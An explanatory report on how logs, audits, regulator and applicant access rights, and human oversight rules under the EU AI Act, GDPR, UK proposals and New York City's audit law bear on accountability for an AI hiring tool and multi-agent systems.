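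| e₃: at 10:14:34 the recruiter clicks "approve" | h₃ = 42da | 1d67 |

Suppose the employer later changes the time in e₂ to 10:09:30, so that the recruiter seems to have spent five minutes on the decision instead of four seconds. This changes h₂ and therefore h₃, which depends on it. If a regulator received the original h₃ on the day of the decision, it can see that the log no longer matches.

Without that outside copy, the employer could change e₂ and recalculate the later fingerprints so that the chain remained consistent. It could also delete the most recent entries without leaving a visible break. In *Right to History*, Zhang (2026) describes a tamper-evident log for AI systems running on personal computers and acknowledges a similar weakness, which is that someone with full control of the computer could stop the logging software and rebuild the whole record.

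Zhang's system uses a Merkle tree instead of a simple chain. It combines fingerprints in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until one fingerprint is left. This makes individual entries easier to check. In a log of 10,000 entries, proving that one belongs takes only 448 bytes, or 14 fingerprints of 32 bytes each. An employer could prove that our applicant's entry was in the log without handing over everyone else's. The median delay per logged action was under 1.3 milliseconds, so speed should not be much of an obstacle for a hiring tool.

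Neither method can show that an entry was true when the system wrote it. If a colleague was using the recruiter's account, or the computer's clock was wrong, the chain preserves the mistake. A digital signature can tie an entry to the key of a particular person or machine, but the key holder can still sign a false statement. If the system never recorded an event, the chain does not reveal that an entry is missing.

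### Questions a record can settle

Even a complete and truthful log may not answer an investigator's question. Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, proposes a test for this, called evidentiary adequacy. A record can settle a yes-or-no question only if some procedure would always get the right answer from the record alone. No such procedure exists if two different histories could leave the same record but require different answers, because anyone relying on that record would have to give the same answer for both.

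The recruiter's click fails this test if the question is whether he exercised his own judgement. He may have read a printed copy of the application that morning, decided that other candidates were stronger, and then needed only four seconds to confirm his decision. Or he may have clicked "approve" without reading anything. The three log entries would be the same either way. A gap of five minutes would not show that he had considered the application either, since he might have been doing something else.

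More detailed logging can rule out some possibilities. If the log shows that the recruiter had the application open for three minutes, he did not approve the recommendation without opening the application, but he may still have paid little attention to it.

Janssen's test is strict, but investigators often have to decide what probably happened. If the recruiter approved 400 recommended rejections in a row, each within four seconds, it would be hard to believe that he had carefully considered all of them beforehand. The log would be strong evidence of how he worked in general, and somewhat weaker evidence of how he handled this particular application.

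A log may be better at showing whether a recruiter had a chance to exercise judgement than at showing what he was thinking. Janssen argues that to establish that a person could have intervened, a record must show that the person had the authority and enough time to do so. The employer could log whether the recruiter's account allowed him to override the AI tool, how many applications were waiting and when he had to finish. These facts could show that he had no realistic opportunity to do the job properly.

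Janssen thinks that a record can support a legal finding about particular events only if it connects the events to the relevant legal categories and shows how the events relate to each other. A log entry that reads "message sent" cannot establish that protected data left a company unless the log also identifies the contents as protected and the recipient as an outsider. These labels can be false, so a record that includes them can still lead to a wrong finding. Janssen's test does not cover questions that depend on a pattern across many decisions, such as whether a hiring tool discriminates.

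Janssen has planned an experiment but has not reported any results. Three panels of experts would consider the same cases. The first would see only a log of actions, the second would also see how information passed between those actions, and the third would see the legal categories as well. Janssen accepts that the theory would be false or trivial in that setting if the first panel did as well as the third on questions about relations between events.

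### Approvals in software development

Software companies already keep detailed records of who changed what, so their records are a useful place to look for evidence of human checks. AI agents, systems that choose and carry out the many steps of a task themselves, now write much of these companies' code. An agent may write a change and submit it for approval before anyone adds it to the main version of the software.

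Farrag and Saber studied what evidence these approvals leave. They collected 121 items, including documentation for four coding tools and 18 policy documents from seven providers. For each of nine events, from assigning a task to releasing the software, they noted who could act, who had to check the work and what record remained.

This gave them 36 combinations of tool and event. For none of these combinations did they find documentation of a record showing that someone had carried out the checks that providers' terms require of users. The audit log of GitHub, a platform where developers store and review code, records that someone submitted a review, but not whether the reviewer approved the change or only commented on it. GitHub keeps the entry for only 180 days.

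By default, GitHub also requires a person to click a button before certain automated processes run on an agent's code, but the person can do this without reading the code. When Cursor's agent approves a low-risk change itself, it is unclear from the documentation whether the approval would look different from a person's. An investigator might therefore be unable to tell whether a person had considered the change.

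The study covers what companies say in their documents, not what developers do, and readers can easily miss something in a large set of documents. Farrag and Saber originally made eight claims that particular controls or records were undocumented, and later readers refuted five of them. The finding about missing evidence of checks held up when they went through the documents, but it could still be wrong.

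Farrag and Saber also cite research on actual software projects by Peralta and colleagues, who inspected by hand 717 of 9,799 agent-written changes that people had reviewed. Among the accepted changes, 5.5 per cent had no visible trace of interaction with a reviewer. Among the rejected ones, 33.1 per cent had no observable reason for the rejection. Some reviewers may have read the code carefully without writing anything down, but nobody can tell from the records whether they did.

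### AI agents and delegated authority

Suppose the employer replaces its scoring tool with an AI agent. The agent extracts dates from each CV, looks up the applicant's former employers, compares the results with the job description, writes a summary and sends the rejection. It may delegate some of these tasks to other agents. A single rejection could involve dozens of steps that no person approves individually.

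An investigator would need to know whether each agent was allowed to do what it did. As Janssen explains, the log must show that the agent used a permission, and also that someone had granted it, that it covered the action and that nobody had revoked it by then. Zhang's system tries to control delegation in advance. Only people can create agents, and an agent can pass on only part of its remaining permissions and budget. The system can also hold specified actions until a person approves them.

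Steps that are each permitted can together cause harm. In an example from Janssen, one agent is allowed to read confidential information about a business deal, and another is allowed to send messages to a trading desk. A violation occurs only if information from the first agent reaches the trading desk through the second, and a log that lists the two actions separately cannot show whether this happened. The log would have to record where the message's contents came from. Even then, it might miss information that a person copied from one screen to another.

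### Finding the step that caused the harm

Suppose the log shows that the hiring agent misread our applicant's dates and later rejected her. The mistake may have caused the rejection, or the agent may have rejected her for another reason. Even a complete log records only what the agent did, so to find out, an investigator has to ask what the agent would have done if it had read the dates correctly.

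The reasoning that a language model writes out may not help, because it does not always reflect how the model actually reached its output.

Researchers can rerun a step and see whether the outcome changes. Mahale uses an artificial chain of four steps, each producing a 0 or a 1, to show how difficult the results are to interpret. Only the step that retrieves information and the final step, which acts on it, affect the outcome. The final step copies the retrieved value 90 per cent of the time and reverses it otherwise. The outcome is the average of these two steps' values.

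Suppose both values were 1 in the original run, so the outcome was also 1. The table shows how much the outcome changes on average when a researcher reruns each step. Depending on the method, all later steps either make fresh random choices or keep the random draws from the original run.

| Step | Change with fresh randomness | Change with original randomness |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant step | −0.50 | 0 |
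| Retrieval | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| Another irrelevant step | −0.05 | 0 |
| Final action | −0.05 | −0.05 |

With fresh randomness, the first step seems as important as the retrieval, although it has no influence on the outcome. Rerunning the first step also reruns the retrieval. Keeping the original randomness avoids this problem, but in about one original run in ten, the final action reverses the retrieved value. The retrieval's direct effect on the outcome and its effect through the final action then cancel out exactly, so the retrieval's measured total effect is zero, the same as for a step that does nothing.

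Mahale also compared two rules for picking the decisive step, which disagreed in 52 of 60 runs. One, from earlier research, picks the last step with a detectable effect, and it chose the final action every time. The other picks the step with the largest effect when the original randomness is kept, and it usually chose the retrieval. Both answers are reasonable. For our applicant, the equivalent choice is between the misread dates and the action that made her rejection final. An engineer fixing the software would probably care more about the dates, while someone asking where a person could still have stopped the rejection would look at the last action.

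Mahale's results come from mathematics and simulations. A planned experiment would test whether the signals in existing monitoring tools, such as how long a step took, identify the steps that caused a decision. Mahale has not run it because no suitable working system was available.

### Dividing responsibility among agents

Often no single step is decisive. If either of two agents would have rejected the applicant on its own, removing one makes no difference, so by a simple removal test, neither caused the rejection. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) addresses this by assigning degrees of responsibility, which measure causal involvement rather than moral responsibility.

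In their system, every agent signs its messages and identifies the earlier messages on which it acted. The system first excludes commands that never took effect. It then looks for a smallest set of actions, X, that would have prevented the harm if they had been different. It may need to hold some other actions, W, as they actually were. Each agent responsible for an action in X receives a score of

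1 / (|X| + |W|)

where |X| and |W| are the numbers of actions in each set. If preventing the rejection would have required changing both agents' actions, and nothing else had to be held fixed, each agent scores 1/2. The system reruns the events to check its conclusions and separately records whether each agent breached a duty assigned to it beforehand.

Du and Chen tested this on groups of agents solving school mathematics problems. One agent planned the work, three solved the problem, another combined their answers and the last checked the result. The researchers generated three sets of 480 cases and deliberately introduced faults. They could analyse the causes of 145 failures, and in 138 of these a solver and the combining agent were jointly responsible. In those cases, an investigator who named only the solver that made the mistake would have missed the agent that should have prevented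 it from affecting the final answer.

The researchers compared their method, Audita, with a language model that read the log and named a culprit. Audita's responsibility scores differed from the correct ones by 0.159 on average, and the language model's by 0.589. However, the "correct" scores used the same definition of responsibility as Audita, which gave it an advantage. The language model, Qwen2.5-72B, was also well behind the best models of 2026.

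A stronger model would not solve every problem. Some of the researchers' simulated robot accidents had different causes but identical transcripts, because a command reached the machine in one version and not in the other. No model could tell them apart from the transcript alone, which is the difficulty Janssen's test identifies. When nobody was responsible for an accident, the language model also named a culprit in every run, even though the instructions allowed it to answer "none". An employer that asked a chatbot to find the culprit in its logs might therefore get a confident answer even if nobody was responsible.

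Audita's verdicts depend heavily on the duties that people assign to the agents. When Du and Chen changed only those duties, the verdict on who was culpable changed in 69.8 per cent of cases, although the causes stayed the same. They also proved that no audit that uses only such a record can both clear every agent that followed its duties and catch every wrong output that caused harm, because an agent can follow all its instructions and still make an honest mistake.

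### What an agent's log would need to contain

Companies would have to keep much more than a list of actions to investigate causes in this way. Mahale recommends recording the inputs and outputs of every step, which earlier output each step used, the software versions and the state of any outside source the agent consulted. The record must also allow researchers to reproduce the original random choices. Mahale says that building this in from the start costs almost nothing, but that nobody can add the information afterwards.

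Reproducing a model's behaviour is difficult. Mahale cites an experiment in which Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, sent the same prompt 1,000 times to a model with its randomness set to zero. The model produced 80 different answers because the way the server grouped requests affected its calculations. Once the researchers corrected this, all 1,000 answers were identical. An employer using a model on someone else's servers may not be able to make that correction, so it could get only a statistical estimate of what would have happened. Some steps also should not be repeated, such as sending the applicant a rejection.

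The AI Act does not require logs of this kind. Mahale suggests keeping them for ten years, like the technical documentation, instead of six months, which could conflict with data protection rules on how long companies may store personal information. The employer, the agent's provider and the supplier of its language model may also each hold some of the records. They would then need a shared identifier to match the records of our applicant's case, and the Act does not require them to create one.

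## Who may inspect the records

The AI Act reserves access to each company's logs mainly for regulators, so the rejected applicant cannot get them just by asking. The applicant has a right to an explanation instead. Outside auditors usually see only what a company agrees to show them. By Bovens's definition, the records make a company accountable only if one of these forums can read them, ask questions and act on the answers.

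### What regulators can demand

Under Article 21 (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu), an authority can send a provider a reasoned request, which must say why the authority wants the material. The provider must then hand over the documents that show its system complies, along with any automatic logs it controls.

The Act's main enforcers are national market surveillance authorities. According to the European Commission's *Article 74* page, providers must give them full access to the documentation and the training and testing data they need for their work. The authorities can see the source code only if they need it to assess compliance and have found other tests and documents insufficient. This restriction may matter little for the hiring tool, because a machine-learning model's behaviour depends largely on numbers it has learned from data. Reading the code might not reveal why the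 tool gives low scores to people with career breaks.

The authorities can run their own tests instead of relying on the provider's. The EU's general law on market surveillance, which also covers AI systems, lets them acquire products under a cover identity and examine them. Article 74 of the AI Act allows them to do this remotely. An official could pose as an employer, buy access to the hiring tool and submit pairs of applications that differ only in a career break.

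The authority in charge depends on how a company uses the system. Financial supervisors inspect AI that banks use in direct connection with financial services, such as credit scoring. A different authority would probably inspect a bank's hiring tool, because recruiting staff is not a financial service.

National public bodies that supervise or enforce EU law on fundamental rights, such as discrimination law, can also obtain records under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 77*. They ask the market surveillance authority for the documents, as the data protection site rgpd.com explains in its guide to *Article 77*, and can have it organise tests of the system. Because women take more career breaks than men, such a body might take more interest in our applicant's case than an authority checking whether the provider had kept the right files.

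Both kinds of authority must treat what they obtain as confidential, so the applicant cannot count on seeing a test report that shows the provider knew about the error, even if an official has read it.

### The applicant's request

Suppose the provider launched the tool after the high-risk duties began in December 2027, and the recruiter rejected our applicant in January 2028. She writes to the employer in February, when the logs should still exist.

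Before a rejected job applicant can ask to see the records, she has to know that the employer used AI. Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires employers to tell applicants when a high-risk system makes or assists in decisions about them, and Colorado will also require notices. Without a notice, she might assume that a person had read her application and preferred someone else.

She can then rely on two rights. Article 15 of the GDPR entitles her to a copy of the personal data the employer holds about her, which should include her score. The employer normally has a month to reply. Article 86 of the AI Act entitles her to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, this right covers decisions that an organisation bases on output from most Annex III systems. The decision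 must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The article sets no deadline and does not mention the logs.

Article 15 also entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. Lawyers long disagreed about whether this was a right to an explanation. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and public values, noted shortly before the EU adopted the AI Act that opinion had moved towards recognising one.

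In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *CK v Dun & Bradstreet Austria* on what people may learn about automated decisions made about them. A mobile phone company had refused CK a contract costing about €10 a month because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found CK's finances inadequate. The Court held that CK was entitled to know which personal data Dun & Bradstreet had used and how, in terms an ordinary person could understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, but it might be enough to explain how far different data would have changed the result.

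For our applicant, such an explanation might read: "The tool recorded two years of relevant experience and gave you 38 out of 100. With nine years, it would have given you 71." If she has in fact worked for nine years, she can spot the mistake. If the employer told her only that other candidates were "a closer match", she would have nothing to check. BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) argues that explanations under Article 86 must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. BEUC lobbies for consumers, but its test seems reasonable, since an explanation that cannot expose an error is of little use to someone who suspects one.

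The employer would gain little by arguing that the Austrian ruling concerns decisions made solely by automated means, whereas a recruiter made this one. If the recruiter's involvement takes the case outside the GDPR's rule on automated decisions, Article 86 of the AI Act still requires the employer to explain the tool's role. That article covers decisions people make based on an AI system's output, and it applies where EU law does not already provide the same right.

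The greater difficulty is that the employer may not know the answer. It holds the recruiter's clicks, while the provider may hold the rest:

| Evidence | Likely holder | Applicant's access | Regulator's access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her score | Both companies | A copy from the employer | Yes |
| The employment dates the tool extracted | Provider, if it logged them | A copy, if the employer can obtain them | Yes |
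| How long the recruiter had her application open | Employer, if it logged this | Perhaps as part of the explanation | Yes |
| Error rates for people with career breaks | Provider | Only if the employer has them and chooses to share them | Yes |
| Why the model penalises career breaks | Possibly nobody | None | Can test the system to find out |

Article 86 puts the duty to explain on the employer alone, although the employer has no right to see the provider's technical file. Under data protection law, a provider that processes applications on an employer's behalf must help it answer requests like this one, so the employer should be able to get the extracted dates. The employer has a weaker claim to the test results, which are not data about the applicant.

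The employer could also run its own test by correcting the dates in our applicant's CV, putting it through the tool again and comparing the scores. This would come close to the explanation that the Court suggested. But if the provider has updated the tool since January, the score may differ for reasons unrelated to the dates.

If the provider refuses to cooperate because of trade secrets, the applicant can rely on the Austrian ruling, in which the Court held that a company cannot withhold information simply by calling it a trade secret. The company must give the disputed material to a data protection authority or a court, which weighs the secret against the person's right to know. The applicant could then get the part she needs without seeing the whole scoring method, although she may have to wait much longer than a month.

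She can also complain to a market surveillance authority. The European Commission's *Market surveillance authorities under AI Act* describes complaints from individuals as essential to enforcement, and anyone with grounds to suspect a breach may make one. The authority can obtain and match both companies' records, order changes to the tool and impose penalties. However, its task is to enforce the Act, and it might have the tool corrected for future applicants without deciding whether this applicant should have had an interview. She would need a separate claim to get compensation. In some product liability cases, a court can order the defendant to disclose evidence.

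### Causes and remedies in the United Kingdom

A British applicant could have more trouble, because the UK has no equivalent of the AI Act. The Joint Committee on Human Rights, whose members come from both Houses of Parliament, examined whether existing law protects people from harm by AI. After taking more than 70 written submissions and holding ten sessions with witnesses, it concluded in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that the law was "patchy and confused" and would leave some people without redress.

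The committee found two obstacles that would affect our applicant. People often do not know that an organisation has used AI in a decision about them, and even when they do, it can be unclear why the system produced its result. She would have to overcome both to show that she was rejected because of the misread dates and not because other candidates were stronger.

British lawyers disagree about how serious the second obstacle is. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts, says that courts can in principle apply the ordinary rules on causation to AI, according to a summary by the law firm Mills & Reeve. Under the usual test, a court asks whether the harm would have happened "but for" the defendant's conduct. The taskforce accepts that opaque systems can make this question hard to answer, and the test does not help an applicant who lacks the evidence to use it.

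*Written evidence (RAI0087) submitted to the Joint Committee on Human Rights*, an academic submission, proposes reversing the burden of proof for victims of algorithmic discrimination. The employer would then have to show that the tool had not treated the applicant unfairly. This would give employers a strong reason to demand better logs from the provider before buying a tool, but it could also make an honest employer liable because the provider had kept poor records.

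The committee was more concerned about the companies that develop AI. It found that they have too much freedom to pass liability to the organisations that use their systems. *Human rights committee urges UK government to introduce new AI legislation* (So, 2026) quotes the committee as saying that existing laws do not target whoever is best placed to spot and prevent a risk. In our case, the employer can explain why it trusted the score, but the provider was best placed to find the error.

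The committee therefore wants duties of care and disclosure for every company in the supply chain. Rijo (2026) reports in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* that organisations would have to say when they use AI systems with significant effects on people and explain fully what they use them for. The committee's announcement, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), also proposes a single regulator that would receive concerns about AI and could punish companies.

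With a single regulator, the applicant would at least know where to complain. According to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*, at least 13 UK regulators have responsibilities related to AI. They told the committee in February 2026 that they needed more money and closer cooperation as well as legal powers. The government had two months to respond to the report, but Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* says that the deadline passed without any commitments.

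### What outside auditors can see

Regulators cannot examine every hiring tool, and most applicants will never ask for an explanation. Auditors, who systematically check a system or organisation against set standards, could find errors before anyone complains. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) distinguishes internal audits by a company's own staff from external audits by independent people. Internal auditors can usually see more, but companies rarely publish the findings and outsiders tend not to trust them. External auditors are more credible but need access to the system and its records.

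Poor documentation makes auditors' work harder. Verma and colleagues describe developers who regard it as optional and too slow for a fast-moving industry. If nobody recorded how a hiring tool's training data were selected, an auditor might detect that the tool underrates people with career breaks but be unable to explain why.

Auditors can sometimes work without a company's cooperation. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a tool that American courts used to predict whether defendants would reoffend. Its reporters obtained thousands of scores through a public records request and compared them with what the defendants later did. They found that the tool wrongly labelled Black defendants as high-risk much more often than white defendants. The developer disputed their measure of fairness, but others could examine the dispute using the reporters' data. Private employers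 do not have to release applicants' scores under public records requests, so an auditor of our hiring tool would need either the employer's consent or a large number of invented applications.

### New York City's audit law

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required audits of automated tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement in hiring and promotion. An employer must have an independent auditor test the tool for bias no more than a year before using it, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates.

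For a tool that gives scores, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. The impact ratio compares this share with that of the most successful group:

impact ratio = group's share above the median / highest share for any group

Suppose 500 women and 500 men apply, and 230 women (46 per cent) and 270 men (54 per cent) score above the median. The women's impact ratio is 0.46 / 0.54, or about 0.85. The law sets no minimum ratio, and an employer may keep using a tool with a poor result.

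The audit must compare applicants by sex, race and ethnicity, but it doesn't have to compare them by employment history. Our applicant could learn from the summary that women scored somewhat lower than men, but not that the tool misreads career breaks or whether it had misread hers.

In 2024, Lucas Wright and colleagues published *Null Compliance*, a study of how employers responded in the law's early months. For the study, 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers for the required material. They found audit reports from 18 employers, about 5 per cent, and notices to candidates from 13.

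The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such tools, and others may have decided that the law did not cover their tools because recruiters had enough say in decisions. Employers make that judgement themselves and do not have to publish it. The researchers called the result "null compliance" because an outsider cannot tell an exempt employer from one that is ignoring the law.

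The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection could have investigated further. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reported on the department's enforcement of the law. The department had received only two complaints about hiring tools. It had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but the Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The staff also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 helpline, and 75 per cent of the calls did not reach the department.

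The 17 cases are only potential breaches, and neither study measured whether the audits made any tool fairer. But the Comptroller's findings show that the small number of complaints is poor evidence that employers were complying. Applicants who received no notice had little reason to complain, and those who did call might not have got through. A duty to publish audits therefore needs an authority that looks for missing audits, and employers that claim an exemption should probably have to say so publicly.

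Large AI developers have made broader promises. According to So, Anthropic and OpenAI committed in September 2026 to give outside evaluators desks, access badges and company laptops. In December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work before they know what standards to apply.

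These commitments are voluntary. Their value will depend on which files the auditors can open, whether they can publish criticism and who can dismiss them. Even a thorough audit of a general-purpose model might not reveal how a hiring tool built on it treats applicants with career breaks.

### Accountability capture

Greater access would not solve every problem, because people behave differently when they know others may read the records. In *Accountability Capture*, Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues (2025) use the title phrase to describe how organisations rearrange their work to produce records for accountability, and the effects that follow. They adapted the idea from Philip Agre, who argued in 1993 that organisations often have to reorganise an activity before computers can track it.

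In the hiring case, the employer would first divide the recruiter's work into events that software can detect, such as opening an application, viewing a score and clicking "reject". It would then set the order of these events, require recruiters to follow it, install the logging software and analyse the results. A recruiter who used to read applications on paper would have to read them on a screen, because otherwise there would be no record that he had read them.

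A recruiter could also satisfy the hiring log by opening an application and not reading it. Chappidi and colleagues describe something similar in offices that track attendance, where employees tap in with their passes and soon leave. Amazon responded by requiring visits to last at least two hours. An employer could add more checks to the hiring log, but then recruiters would have more requirements to meet and perhaps less time to read applications.

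To see whether such effects occur in practice, the researchers recruited 400 people with software experience through an online platform. They selected those who said they had worked with or managed algorithmic systems, until they had 100 responses from 21 countries. The survey asked what respondents' organisations recorded, why, and what had changed as a result.

Of the 100 respondents, 87 said that their organisations kept automatic records of their systems. Twenty-two said that employees had changed their behaviour after record-keeping began, often by working more carefully. Twenty-three said that employees had tried to resist or avoid the record-keeping. One respondent described people making mass changes to information to meet their performance targets, then reversing the changes after an audit. An auditor who saw only the records from the day of the audit would have had no reason to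 suspect anything.

The answers also suggest who mainly benefits from the records. Seventy-four respondents said their organisations used them to monitor or improve a system's performance, and 47 to monitor or improve the performance of staff. Only 31 mentioned legal or regulatory compliance. Forty-one said their organisations recorded information about users, but only 9 mentioned other people affected by the system's output, such as our applicant. The hiring log might therefore be much more useful to the recruiter's manager than to the applicant.

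The survey is small and relies on respondents' accounts of their organisations. Most respondents had no more than five years' experience, and few may have seen how regulators used the records. Of the 58 respondents who said that record-keeping had changed their organisations, 50 considered the changes positive, which is evidence against a gloomy conclusion. The study shows that the harmful effects can occur, but not how common they are among employers that use hiring tools.

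Better-designed records could reduce these problems. Chappidi and colleagues suggest policies that restrict the use of accountability records for monitoring workers, and regular checks that the recorded events still describe the work properly. They also recommend consulting the people the records affect. The employer in our case could ask recruiters how they actually read applications, let them note that they had used a paper copy, and keep the timings out of their performance reviews. Recruiters would then have less reason to leave applications open just to increase the recorded time.

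Deleting more data is a riskier solution. The researchers mention a British police force that deleted images of people its face-recognition system had not matched, to protect their privacy. This later made it harder to assess whether the system was fair. An employer that quickly deleted rejected applicants' files would also protect their privacy, but it would destroy evidence they might need. It could instead keep the files for as long as applicants can bring claims, and let only the staff who handle complaints open them.

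## Human oversight in European law

Records and audits mostly help after a decision has harmed someone. EU law also tries to prevent such harm by involving people in automated decisions. The GDPR restricts important decisions that a machine makes alone, and the AI Act requires companies to make it possible for people to oversee high-risk systems effectively. The two laws call for different kinds of human involvement, so an employer can comply with one and break the other.

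### Gates, switches and later reviews

Companies use "human in the loop" to describe a recruiter who must approve every rejection, a manager who can stop the tool if something looks wrong, and an analyst who reviews last month's rejections. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes these roles by what happens if the person does nothing.

They call the person's role constitutive, like a gate, if no decision can take effect without the person. Only this person is "in the loop" in their sense. The role is corrective, like a switch, if the system decides by default and the person can prevent or change the result. If the recruiter goes to lunch, rejections wait for him when his role is constitutive but go out without him when it is corrective. The difference can still look small. A well-known scale of automation from 2000, for example, places a computer that acts once a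 person approves right next to one that gives the person a limited time to object.

Corrective roles also differ in timing. A manager who watches the tool as it runs can stop our applicant's rejection, while an analyst who reads the logs a month later can usually only change how the tool treats future applicants. If the employer holds all rejections until a review on Friday, the reviewer can still stop them, so Baum and Laux group this review with live supervision despite the delay.

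A person can also set limits before the system acts. In Baum and Laux's example, a self-driving car brakes in an emergency too fast for anyone to intervene, but someone can adjust beforehand how readily it brakes. The same car might require the driver to confirm lane changes and let the driver override its route, so one person can have several roles at once.

A person's role therefore depends on the decision in question. The rejection can't go out until the recruiter clicks, but he has no part in producing the score. If the score effectively determines who gets an interview, it may be misleading to say that a human made the decision.

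### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The preamble mentions online recruitment without human intervention as an example.

There are three exceptions. An organisation may make such a decision if it is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. Where the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. This review happens after the decision, so even if our applicant wins, the job may already have gone to someone else.

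If "solely" is read literally, an employer could escape Article 22 by paying someone to click "approve". Baum and Laux think the wording has this weakness, since a person who approves everything is still a necessary part of the process. EU data protection authorities adopted stricter guidelines in 2018, under which human involvement counts only if the person has the authority and competence to change the decision and considers all the relevant data. The guidelines do not bind courts, but an employer that ignored them would take a considerable risk.

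According to the 2018 guidelines, an employer with tens of thousands of applications may need software to draw up a shortlist. Our employer has 1,000, which a recruiter could read in about 83 hours at five minutes each, so it would be harder to argue that automated rejection was necessary. Consent is unlikely to work as an alternative justification, because people who want a job are rarely free to refuse.

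### The SCHUFA judgment

In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case involving SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving SCHUFA's assessment of her, and she asked the agency what data it held and how it had used them. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in general terms. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

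The Court held in *SCHUFA* (C-634/21) that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to a refusal almost every time. The Court was concerned that people would otherwise lose their protection. The scoring agency would have no duties to them under Article 22 because it had not made the final decision, and the lender could not explain a calculation it had not done.

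The case was about credit, but its reasoning also applies to recruitment. If the tool gives low scores to 600 of the 1,000 applicants and the recruiter rejects 594 of them, the employer will find it hard to deny that the recruiter draws strongly on the score. The employer has a much better argument if the recruiter rejects 400 and puts 200 through. The Court set no percentage, and a high rate of agreement would not be conclusive, because a careful recruiter would also agree with a very accurate tool nearly all the time. A court would also have to look at how the recruiter worked, perhaps using the logs.

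SCHUFA was responsible for its own scoring. The provider of a hiring tool more often processes applications on the employer's behalf, and the employer is then probably responsible under the GDPR for both the score and the rejection. If so, the employer could not defend itself by saying that the provider's software made the decision.

### The proposal to change Article 22

The EU has not changed Article 22 of the GDPR, but it may do so soon. The package behind the AI Act amendment that the EU adopted in July 2026 includes a separate proposal, also called the Digital Omnibus, that would amend the GDPR.

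In its November 2025 proposal, the European Commission sought to replace the right not to be subject to automated decisions with a statement of when organisations may make them. It also sought to specify that an automated decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made it. This would help the employer in our example, which could no longer lose the argument simply because a recruiter had 83 hours available. The applicant could still ask for human intervention afterwards.

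National governments, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, had doubts. The Council's first compromise appeared to drop the changes to the structure of Article 22, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), a review by a network of digital rights groups. But the article was still under negotiation in May, when the Council's revised draft, *Digital Omnibus* (2026), again included amendments to it. The Council announced an agreed position on 21 October in *Digital rulebook* (2026). Final negotiations could begin only once the European Parliament had settled its own position, as White explains in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. On 19 November a coalition of campaigners was still urging lawmakers not to sacrifice people's rights, in LDH's *Un an plus tard, une large coalition lance un appel aux législateurs* (2026).

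### What the AI Act requires of overseers and employers

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The purpose is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse. The overseer must be able to do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

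| Ability required by Article 14 | What it could mean for the recruiter |
|---|---|
| Understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly | He knows that the tool underrates people with career breaks, and notices if it starts giving many more of them low scores. |
| Remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output despite evidence against it | He knows that seeing a score of 38 may put him off a good application. |
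| Interpret the output correctly | He can tell whether 38 means a poor match or a CV that the tool could not read properly. |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system | He can advance an applicant with a low score. |
| Intervene in the system or stop it safely | He can prevent the tool from scoring any more applications. |

The provider may build oversight measures into the product or specify measures for the deployer to carry out. The provider of the hiring tool could, for example, hide the score until the recruiter has read the application, or instruct employers to have their recruiters read the application first.

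Article 26 then requires the employer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. This duty is separate because a recruiter may be poorly prepared to oversee even a well-designed tool. If he needs a director's permission each time he uses the override button, the provider may have complied with Article 14 while the employer has given him too little authority. If he has full authority but must handle 400 applications a day, he arguably lacks support.

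The Act does not specify how many hours of training a recruiter needs or how many applications are too many. It also confirms that employers may organise their own staff and resources when they carry out the provider's oversight measures. McClune (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop*, complains that nobody explains how to do the overseer's job or who should do it. Many companies, she writes, let senior staff go and now pay them as contractors to supervise the software that replaced them. This slightly overstates the lack of guidance, because Article 26 describes the sort of person the employer must choose. But two employers could read the same words and give their recruiters very different working conditions.

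Article 26 also requires action when a problem goes beyond one applicant. If the employer has reason to think that using the tool as instructed may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend the tool and inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority. A recruiter who sees qualified people with career breaks repeatedly getting low scores may be the first to have such a reason. The recruiter needs to be able to report it, preferably to someone who is able to suspend the tool in the middle of a recruitment round.

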